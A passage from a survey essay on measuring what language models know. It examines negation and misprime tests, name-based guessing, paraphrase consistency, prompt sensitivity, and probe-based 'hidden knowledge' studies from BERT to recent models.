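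### "Not" and misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested whether BERT's answers depend on what the sentence states. They added "not" or a similar word to each of LAMA's templates. BERT-large's top answer stayed the same for 45% of prompts in many-to-one relations, 54% in many-to-many relations and 23% in one-to-one relations.

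Negating a statement sometimes made the wrong answer more probable. BERT-large gave "Plato" a probability of about 22% for "Platonism is named after [MASK]" and about 79% for "Platonism is not named after [MASK]". In other cases its answer changed sensibly, from "Toyota" for "Lexus is owned by [MASK]" to "Ferrari" for the negated version.

Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models mostly choose words that occur with the subject and ignore the negation. Their results are good evidence against the idea that BERT treats the prompt as a statement that could be true or false. They are weaker evidence that BERT hasn't stored the facts, because a model that ignores "not" could still have learned that Toyota owns Lexus. The Plato example is also doubtful because the answer is part of the word "Platonism".

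They also trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, such as "$x$ is good" and "$x$ is not bad". It recalled about 90% of the positive and negative sentences it had trained on, but got only about 20% right on new ones that followed from the same patterns. When they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it got all of the new ones right. So BERT can store negative facts and can learn how negation works, but it did not learn negation by predicting hidden words.

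Their second test used only prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. They put a misleading word, or "misprime", before each prompt. For example, "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" changed the answer from "fly" to "talk". The table shows the share of these prompts that BERT got wrong after the misprime was added.

| Misprime | Example before "Munich is located in [MASK]" | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
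|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 12.7% | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Correct answer to another fact in the relation | "Somalia?" | 20.6% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked high | "Prussia?" | 30.1% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" | 28.1% | 41.2% | 43.9% |

When filling in Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, BERT-large gave the right answer, Moscow, a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%. Adding "Kiev?" before the prompt raised Kiev's probability to almost 100% and lowered Moscow's to about 0.2%.

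A person would ignore the extra word, but BERT's failure to do so doesn't prove that it had guessed the original answer. Words often recur within a text, so BERT may have learned to repeat a recent word even when it has stored a different answer. A misprime could then hide a fact, as a bad template can. The differences between relations are more informative. When the misprime was a high-ranking wrong answer, BERT kept about 70% of its correct answers about capitals, compared with about 40% in the other relations. BERT also beats the majority baseline by the most on capitals, so both results suggest that it has stored many of them.

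### Knowing a fact and knowing a regularity

Defenders of the scores can reply that people make the same inferences. Anyone who knows that Fulvio is an Italian name would expect Fulvio Tomizza to speak Italian, and BERT learned this true regularity from text. Under Petroni and colleagues' definition, the answer counts as knowledge whatever its source.

The definition is consistent, but it doesn't separate right answers based on knowledge of a particular person from those based only on a regularity, and a user may need that distinction. A regularity gives the right answer for typical cases and the wrong one for exceptions such as Ceccaldi. Right answers that rest only on a regularity inflate the score if it is meant to show how many facts about particular people a model could supply.

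A better reply is that the models still beat the baselines. BERT-base scores 22.8% against the majority baseline's 2.2% when all answers have equal weight, and BERT-large scores 16.5% against 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. But each of these tests blocks only some of the ways to guess. WIKI-UNI still contains names that hint at the answer, and LAMA-UHN still has skewed answers. Xu and colleagues come closer to blocking both by applying their correction to LAMA-UHN. With hand-written templates, BERT-base scored 22.5% and Llama 2 7B, a newer and much larger model, scored 43.5%. This suggests that both models know many particular facts and that Llama 2 knows considerably more.

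Made-up subjects separate facts from regularities more directly. If a model gives Italian a probability of 70% for Tomizza and 65% for a made-up person with a similar name, the name explains nearly all of its confidence. If it gives French 60% for Ceccaldi but only 10% for a made-up person with an equally Italian name, it must have learned something about Ceccaldi himself.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used prompts about invented people to collect examples of models guessing from patterns. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. GPT-2 XL made thousands of confident predictions about these people, so consistent answers don't prove that a model knows a fact. For examples of real recall, they required a confident and correct answer, a well-known subject,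 and no sign that the name or the template had suggested the answer.

They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study where models store facts. For 510 of them, the model had probably relied on a cue such as the subject's name. In a separate check, they found 365 with subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the facts. The two groups may overlap. The checks detect only that a cue was available, so the model may still have known some of these facts.

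The two kinds of right answer also look different inside the network. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's vectors and then restores one internal state at a time to see how much of the answer's probability returns. Restoring middle-layer states at the end of the subject's name had a clear effect for recalled facts, but no single position was decisive for guesses based on regularities. A small classifier used these measurements to distinguish recall, regularities, unconfident guesses and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Some of its success may come from differences in confidence, since the results also varied with how probable the prediction was.

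### The same shortcuts in newer models

Newer models know a great deal about particular people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures, with invented names as a control. When the models recognised a figure, they gave the correct gender and age more than 97% of the time. A name often reveals a person's gender but says little about their age, so the age result is good evidence of specific knowledge.

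Names can still mislead models. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt stated that a person called Li Wei lived in Russia, but Mistral-7B answered according to the name's cultural origin. Llama-3-70B also contradicted its prompt, which placed George Washington in India, and answered "the United States". Llama was relying on a fact about a particular person, so only its error is evidence of such knowledge.

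*NameBERT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 33.6% of 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names. The mix of nationalities among its wrong names was close to the mix among the correct ones. We would expect this if GPT-4o often knew the right country but not the person, much as BERT seemed to know that Conti was Italian. But the match is only in the totals, so it doesn't show that each wrong name had the right nationality.

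Models also still struggle with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that current open and commercial models changed their answers in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when the question was negated. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were almost perfect on positive prompts and much worse on negated ones, even though negation consistently shifted their probabilities in the right direction. The shift was often too small to change the answer, so it did not show up in top-1 accuracy.

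The text before a question can mislead newer models, as in mispriming, but it can also help them retrieve facts they have stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) took related facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had produced while reasoning and put them in the prompt. The model then answered considerably better than it did with filler text, even with its reasoning switched off.

If models were less confident when guessing, a tester could discard the guesses. Kissling and colleagues checked this by comparing confidence with accuracy on BEAR. With one template per relation, BERT-base's confidence differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. The gap was 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 for Gemma-7B. Confidence is a much better guide to whether a newer model is right, but it doesn't distinguish known facts from guesses based on regularities. If a model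 were 80% confident that each person with an Italian name spoke Italian, and were right about 80% of them, its confidence would match its accuracy perfectly even if it knew nothing about the individuals.

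## What it means when rewordings give different answers

A tester who can't tell whether an answer is a stored fact or a guess can reword the prompt and ask again. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives three prompts about the director of the film *War Horse*. A masked language model correctly answered Steven Spielberg to one, but Keanu Reeves and Christopher Nolan to the other two.

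On the lower-bound view, the model has stored the fact and two of the wordings failed to retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests the same of newer models that answer a question correctly but get a paraphrase wrong. On a stricter view, a system that changes its answer with the phrasing doesn't know the fact, and one wording happened to make Spielberg the most likely answer.

The two views lead to different predictions. If bad wording blocks retrieval, most failures should come from odd or unclear templates, and showing the model what kind of answer to give, without teaching it any facts, should remove much of the disagreement. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary even when the wordings are clear and nearly identical, and its right answers should be no more stable than its wrong ones. Both explanations can be true of the same model for different facts.

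Li and colleagues doubt that masked models capture facts robustly, and they blame the way the models are trained. Several titles fit the gap in "[MASK] is an American war film directed by Steven Spielberg", so a model trained on that sentence doesn't learn to link the description firmly to one film. They trained models further on gaps with only one valid answer in Wikidata and report that the models' answers became more accurate and consistent. But the training sentences came from Wikipedia, like the test facts, so the models may just have learned those facts better.

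### Measuring agreement

Suppose that Wikidata gives a person's birthplace as Paris, and that a model answers five rewordings of the question with Paris, Paris, Paris, Lyon and Rome. Consistency is the share of pairs of rewordings that get the same answer. If $c_a$ of the $n$ rewordings get answer $a$, it is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_a c_a (c_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Five rewordings make ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the Paris answers match, so the model's consistency is 30%. This measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so a model that wrongly answered "Lyon" five times would be 100% consistent.

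Whether the model counts as knowing the birthplace depends on how the tester combines the answers. It does if one right answer or a majority is enough, but not if all five must be right. Under the most lenient rule, the model would have received credit even if the recorded city had been Lyon or Rome. Under the strictest, one bad template can make the model fail on every fact in a relation.

### ParaRel

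In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built ParaRel, a dataset for such comparisons with 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They started with LAMA's own templates, added the LPAQA templates that were correct paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for more wordings and wrote others themselves. When students checked a sample, the agreement was 95.5%, so not many of the templates can have changed the meaning.

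Different answers contradict each other only if a question has one right answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has a single object. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which uses an improved version of ParaRel, also measures consistency on such relations. The models could choose only among a relation's recorded objects, which makes the task easier than LAMA's.

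| Model | LAMA's template right | Any template right | All templates right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 23.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 100% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% | 56.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 58.8% | 23.8% | 52.1% |

BERT-large gets credit for knowing 29.5% of the facts under one rule and 65.7% under another. The higher figure includes lucky guesses, as LPAQA's oracle score did. The lower figure may also overstate what the model knows, because always giving the most common answer passes the strictest rule for 23.1% of facts, more than RoBERTa-large does.

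Elazar and colleagues also compared consistency on facts that a model got right with at least one template and facts that it got wrong with every template. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on the first group and 48.1% on the second. The lower-bound view predicts a gap like this, but a habit of giving common answers would also produce one, since a model that says "French" for nearly everyone is both consistent and right about French speakers. The 48.1% also means that BERT-large often repeated its mistakes. For example, it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings the paper prints.

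Some of the disagreements fit both views. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large completed "was born in" correctly with "Amsterdam", but "is native to" with "Madagascar". People mostly say "native to" about plants and animals, so the wording of the second template probably caused the error. But Amsterdam is also a good guess for anyone with a Dutch name.

Unclear wording can't explain every change. Some pairs of templates shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, yet BERT-large still gave different answers to 21% of them. Near-ties, like the one between Rome and Florence for Conti's birthplace, could explain these changes. In such cases the model weakly associates the subject with the right answer, and neither "knows" nor "doesn't know" describes that well.

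Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base to be more consistent. They added a loss for every pair of templates that gave different probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n < m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right]$$

$Q_n$ is the model's distribution over the candidate answers with template $n$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions. Training covered three relations, including the original language of a work, along with ordinary gap-filling. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts the model got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

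BERT can hardly have learned who developed a piece of software from facts about original languages, so the result supports the view that some failures are failures of retrieval. The gain on LAMA's own templates was only 1.8 points, which suggests that BERT mostly became more reliable on facts it already got right with some wordings. More than half of the gain under the strictest rule also appeared without the consistency loss. Training with that loss alone raised consistency to 80.8% but lowered accuracy to 16.9%, below the majority baseline, which shows that training for agreement can destroy knowledge.

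*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extends ParaRel to 45 other languages and reports that models are much less consistent in them than in English. Machine translation of the templates could explain part of the difference, since people reviewed only 11 of the languages.

### Questions, statements and thousands of templates

Larger models can answer questions as well as fill gaps. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, tested 12 models with 560 million to 30 billion parameters. They asked for facts in three formats, with seven paraphrases of each: a sentence to complete, a question, and a statement to judge true or false. These are some of the results for 931 facts about which country a place is in:

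| Model | Completing a sentence | Answering a question | Judging true statements | Judging false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1b1 | 15% | 28% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51% | 31% | 88% | 79% |
| Vicuna-7b | 35% | 73% | 91% | 86% |
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 68% | 88% | 97% | 87% |

Vicuna-7b got more than twice as many facts right when it answered questions as when it completed sentences. One likely reason is that "Which country is [X] situated?" specifies a country, whereas "[X] is located in" could just as well end with a region. But Flan-T5-XXL did better at completing sentences, so no format is best for every model. BLOOMZ-1b1 called almost every statement false, so it got a nearly perfect score on the false ones without needing any knowledge of geography.

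Consistency counts only changes in the top answer. Wang and colleagues also measured how far the right answer's probability moves. In simplified form, for a right answer $o$ and $R$ rewordings,

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} \left| P(o \mid \text{prompt with the answer given}) - P(o \mid \text{rewording } j) \right|$$

Both BLOOMZ-3b and Vicuna-7b named French as Haiti's official language in two wordings. BLOOMZ-3b gave the answer a probability of 0.761 when the prompt began with "French" and 0.527 when it didn't, a distance of 0.234. For Vicuna-7b, the probability fell only from 0.928 to 0.849, a distance of 0.079. Wang and colleagues combined this distance with a measure of how easily misleading words sway the model. Across the 12 models, the combined score had a correlation of −0.85 with average accuracy, so it mostly ranks models as accuracy does. The score is more useful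 for comparing models with similar accuracy, but a confident guess based on a name would also look reliable.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used many more wordings. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase them, and ended up with 4,100 templates after human review. With alternative names for the subjects, that made 6.5 million prompts, or about 260 per question. The facts come mainly from LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA that leaves out the facts whose answers are easiest to guess from the subject's name.

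| Model | Average over templates | Best template for each relation | Any prompt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large trained with whole words masked | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama3-8B, no examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama3-8B, four examples | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| Phi3-small, no examples | 42.6% | 68.3% | 86.4% |
| Phi3-small, four examples | 66.1% | 71.8% | 83.5% |

Adding four completed examples in the same template more than doubled Llama3-8B's average accuracy but hardly changed the share of facts it got right with at least one wording. This is what we would expect if template scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. The examples seem to have shown the model what kind of answer to give, and it gave answers it could already produce with some other wording. The examples could also have hinted at common answers.

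Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on what the models have stored. That column must include some lucky guesses, because the models had about 260 attempts per question. Zhao and colleagues also counted an answer as right if the correct word appeared anywhere in the model's output. Without examples, Llama3-8B gave one-word answers just 16% of the time, so its longer answers had more chances to include the correct word.

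Their consistency figures need care too, because two different right answers can count as a disagreement. The benchmark accepts several answers to some questions, such as both guitar and piano for an instrument that John Lennon played. With five templates per relation and four examples, Llama3-70B was right 82% of the time, but only 46% of its pairs of answers matched. If every question had one right answer, at least 64% of the pairs would have matched at that accuracy, so the 46% makes the model look less reliable than it is.

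### Gaps in natural sentences

Testers can also avoid templates by removing a word from a sentence that someone wrote for another purpose. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) did this with 16 masked models, nine of them trained on biomedical text. For T-REx and Google-RE, they could compare LAMA's templates with Wikipedia sentences that state the same facts.

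| Top-1 accuracy | T-REx, templates | T-REx, natural sentences | Google-RE, templates | Google-RE, natural sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 30% | 56% | 11% | 27% |
| Average of 16 models | 11% | 21% | 2.5% | 9.4% |

BERT-large came first on all four tests, but the order below it changed. On Google-RE, the biomedical model Bioformer ranked 7th with natural sentences and 15th with templates. Such changes are weak evidence about the models, because those in the lower half of the template ranking scored under 1%, and a few answers could move a model several places.

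Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences measure how much a model knows better than templates do, because they give a higher lower bound. This conclusion holds only if the extra right answers come from the model's knowledge and not from clues in the sentence. LAMA's template for the singer Tan Jiexi is "Tan Jiexi (born [MASK])". The Wikipedia sentence gives the day and month before the gap, which makes it clear that a year is missing. It also describes Tan as a Chinese singer-songwriter, which makes a recent year more likely and so helps a model guess.

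Other sentences come closer to stating the answer. For a new biomedical dataset, Shaier and colleagues removed every sentence with brackets, because an abbreviation, as in "penicillin (PCN)", can reveal the hidden name. But one of the remaining sentences has a blank for the gene that encodes the amyloid precursor protein, and that gene is called APP, after the protein's initials.

*MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) made fill-in-the-blank prompts from university textbooks and hid any repeats of the answer in the same paragraph. Yet one prompt still contains part of its answer, "Condorcet method", because it describes a voting method that satisfies "the Condorcet criterion".

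BERT also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have seen the exact sentences in the T-REx test. The biomedical dataset avoids this problem by using abstracts published after the models were trained. A tester could estimate how much the rest of a sentence reveals about the answer by hiding the subject too and checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

### How much wording matters in newer models

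Recent studies mostly use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and their estimates of the effect of wording vary widely. Much of the variation comes from differences in scoring. Some testers compare the probabilities of the answer options, while others let the model write a reply and look for the answer in it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored Gemma-2-9B by option probabilities on a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written replies, the standard deviation was about half a point. Human judges largely agreed with the model judge, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring.

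Hua and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For 88% of a sample of 50 questions, people gave GPT-4.1-mini's answers the same verdict under all 12 versions of the prompt. The 88% includes questions the model got wrong every time. The wording of the questions never changed, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles paraphrases of a fact.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring. Gemma-4-31B scored 88% in the standard set-up. It got 98% of the questions right in at least one set-up but only 4% in all 26.

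The 98% means little, because someone guessing at random among four options 26 times would almost certainly pick the right answer at least once. The 4% may be too low, because Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. When only the order of the options changed, Gemma-4-31B got 80% of the questions right every time. The figure was 41% when only the prompt format changed and 21% when only the scoring changed.

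In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves and averaged the results over six multiple-choice tests. They tried three kinds of paraphrase and recorded the largest drop in accuracy, which was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 0 to 1.2 points for six open-weight models. Changes to individual words, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Paraphrasing therefore changed average accuracy by about a point or less for most of these models, though both commercial models date from 2025. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by using more standard language.

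A stable average can hide unstable answers. If a paraphrase makes 5% of a model's answers wrong and corrects another 5%, the average stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the results into two parts. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance within a question}$$

A question adds the most to the second part when the model gets half of its versions right, and nothing when the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares cover typos and formatting as well as paraphrases, and may include some random variation, since each version ran only once. The figure of about 30% that Faghih and colleagues found in some cases is more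 direct evidence about paraphrases of factual questions, although it includes lucky guesses.

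## Do current models hold facts that their answers miss?

A tester can look for facts that a model's first answer missed by rewording the question. With current models, the tester can also sample hundreds of answers, let the model reason before it answers, or train a classifier on its internal activations. If one of these methods finds a fact that the ordinary answer missed, the model had stored more than that answer showed, unless the test supplied the fact or the model guessed it.

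### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to separate facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't produce when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, from a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again.

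To test storage, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and had it continue, or they ended the passage with a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. In two they asked who the bassist was, and in the other two they gave his name and asked for the band. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly.

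These rules help explain why the best models stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, whatever its form, and the outcomes are independent. It will pass at least one of the two storage tests 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a question elicits a fact less reliably than the original passage does.

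Small models failed mostly because they had not stored the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model lacked 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. BERT-large is smaller than either, so the results for the best models don't show that BERT had stored the facts it got wrong.

Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. Both storage figures are so close to 100% that they couldn't have differed by much, so the smaller gap in storage is weaker evidence than it looks.

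GPT-5 also recalled more of its stored facts when questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text (82.9%) than when they reversed it (74%). Reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose among four options, so Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions. However, the options may have made some of these questions too easy. For example, one of the four options for Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question rules out.

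Phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between questions worded like Wikipedia and more conversational ones. But the comparisons used overall results, which can hide changes to individual answers.

### What reasoning recovers

The effect of reasoning is better evidence that models fail to retrieve stored facts. Reasoning cut the best models' failures to 11–12% of the facts, even though a question about a band's bassist, for example, doesn't take several steps of reasoning to answer.

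With reasoning, models trained to reason got more questions right in nearly every sample. More varied answers would not explain this, because variety should make right answers less consistent, even as it raises the chance that one of the eight sampled answers is right by luck. Variety does seem to explain the results for the larger versions of Gemma 3, which got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. Gemma 3 was not trained to reason, only told to think step by step.

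The storage test also predicted which facts reasoning could recover. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and under 20% of those they had not stored. Inference could explain part of this difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But if the storage test had mostly picked up lucky guesses, it should not have predicted recovery this well.

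*Thinking to Recall* also reports that reasoning produced correct answers to one-step questions that were "effectively unreachable" without it. However, a model can invent facts while it reasons, and these inventions made a wrong final answer more likely. Accuracy improved when the researchers favoured reasoning that contained no invented facts.

A model may store facts that it fails to give even after reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve how they reason for recall.

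### Knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones

All these tests judge a model by what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked instead whether a model's internal activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs do. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different forms of the same name, and $B$ a set of plausible wrong ones. If $S(q, a)$ is a score for answer $a$, the model's knowledge according to that score is

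$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, b)\right]$$

For a given fact, $K$ is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. A model has complete knowledge of the fact if $K = 1$.

The definition allows any score based on the model. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and they tried three of these. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "correct". Their internal score came from a linear classifier probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was right. They say the model has hidden knowledge if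 the internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external one.

The paper gives a real example from Gemma-2-9B, using the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" This B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
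| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By the probe's score, the model counts as knowing this fact completely, even though the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right. The definition only requires the right answers to rank first, however low their scores are.

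In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. They chose questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the recorded answer if the model had never produced it.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four relations, by an average of 40%. This figure is relative, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. A random ranking would seldom do this, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

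In practice, the probe recovered much less. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the sampled answers gave 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. The figure reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the recorded answer to the candidates, which requires already knowing it.

### Whether the probe supplied the answer

A trained probe may have learned something from its examples that the model doesn't know, as Zhang and Bowman warned about probes for grammar. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and removed test questions from its training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Doubling the training set from 1,000 questions to 2,000 hardly improved the probe.

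They also trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to the same question, using only questions the model had answered correctly. If the right answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to one question.

But they don't report running the probe on an untrained network or on a control task, and it could still have used some shortcuts. In the Volvo example, a rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also have ordered all eight pairs correctly. The probe could have learned such a rule from the 500 training questions about manufacturers, the relation on which Zhong and colleagues' word-counting program scored 62%. The probe also did better on questions about spouses, where this explanation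 is less convincing because names rarely repeat from one question to the next.

A probe could use a second shortcut. When a model never wrote the correct answer, that answer came from a database, while the wrong candidates came from the model. If the two differ in style, the probe could partly be detecting well-formed names rather than correct answers.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives some support to these doubts. When models generated the answers, a baseline that used only ten surface features of each answer matched or beat the probes on new data. In a separate test with exact labels, models were asked whether a statement was valid. With no training, the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid statements above invalid ones 89–98% of the time. A probe added 7.6 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.8 points for one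 with 8 billion.

The paper concludes that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. The models ranked the statements well but had the wrong cut-off between "yes" and "no", and changing one number corrected this. This can't fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because their $K$ uses no cut-off and they compared the probe with the model's own probability of "correct". The results may differ because one study tested whether models can judge validity and the other whether they can recall facts such as whom someone married.

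*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model, and the paper infers that models encode knowledge they don't use. But that probe was trained on right answers, so some of its advantage over the model may come from what it learned from them. The second probe often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy, which shows only that the activations also contain that choice.

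Researchers could settle more of these cases if they knew what was in a model's training data. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of both outputs and activations for rarely checking their conclusions against that data. If a fact never appeared there, a probe that seems to detect it must have inferred it or learned it elsewhere.

### Reading probabilities and asking for a judgement

Different ways of testing the same output layer can also give different results. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what models know about English. To test subject-verb agreement, a tester can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method requires the model to answer a question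 about language in addition to knowing the rule.

Four experiments on six models, three Flan-T5 and three GPT-3, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it a question in a prompt. The tasks were to predict a sentence's last word, to choose the more plausible of two endings (such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview), to judge whether a single sentence was good English, and to pick the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less as the task and its wording moved further from plain word prediction. Models that did better than chance also did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged each one alone.

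Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question isn't proof that a model lacks the knowledge. They tested grammar and plausibility in models that are now old, but Gekhman and colleagues made a similar comparison for facts and got the opposite result. In every case, the model's probability of calling an answer "correct" ranked answers better than its probability of writing the answer. One likely reason is that Hu and Levy's sentences differed by as little as one word, while a company's name can have several correct forms that the model is not equally likely to write. Neither method is reliably better, so failing on one of them is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact.

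Outsiders often can't make this comparison, because many providers don't release probabilities. OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and that the researchers could get none for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models they tested. A list of 20 tokens is enough to show that Florence came a close second to Rome as Conti's birthplace, but a tester who sees only the answer can't distinguish that near miss from any other error.

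Sampling partly replaces the missing probabilities, but it works poorly for unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Probes also can't be used on closed models, because they need internal activations. This is why Calderon and colleagues defined storage by what a model writes.

Differences in scoring also make open and closed models harder to compare. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of multiple-choice math questions, scores open models by the probability they assign to each option and closed models by the text they write. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could change a model's measured accuracy considerably.

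### Answers with more than one token

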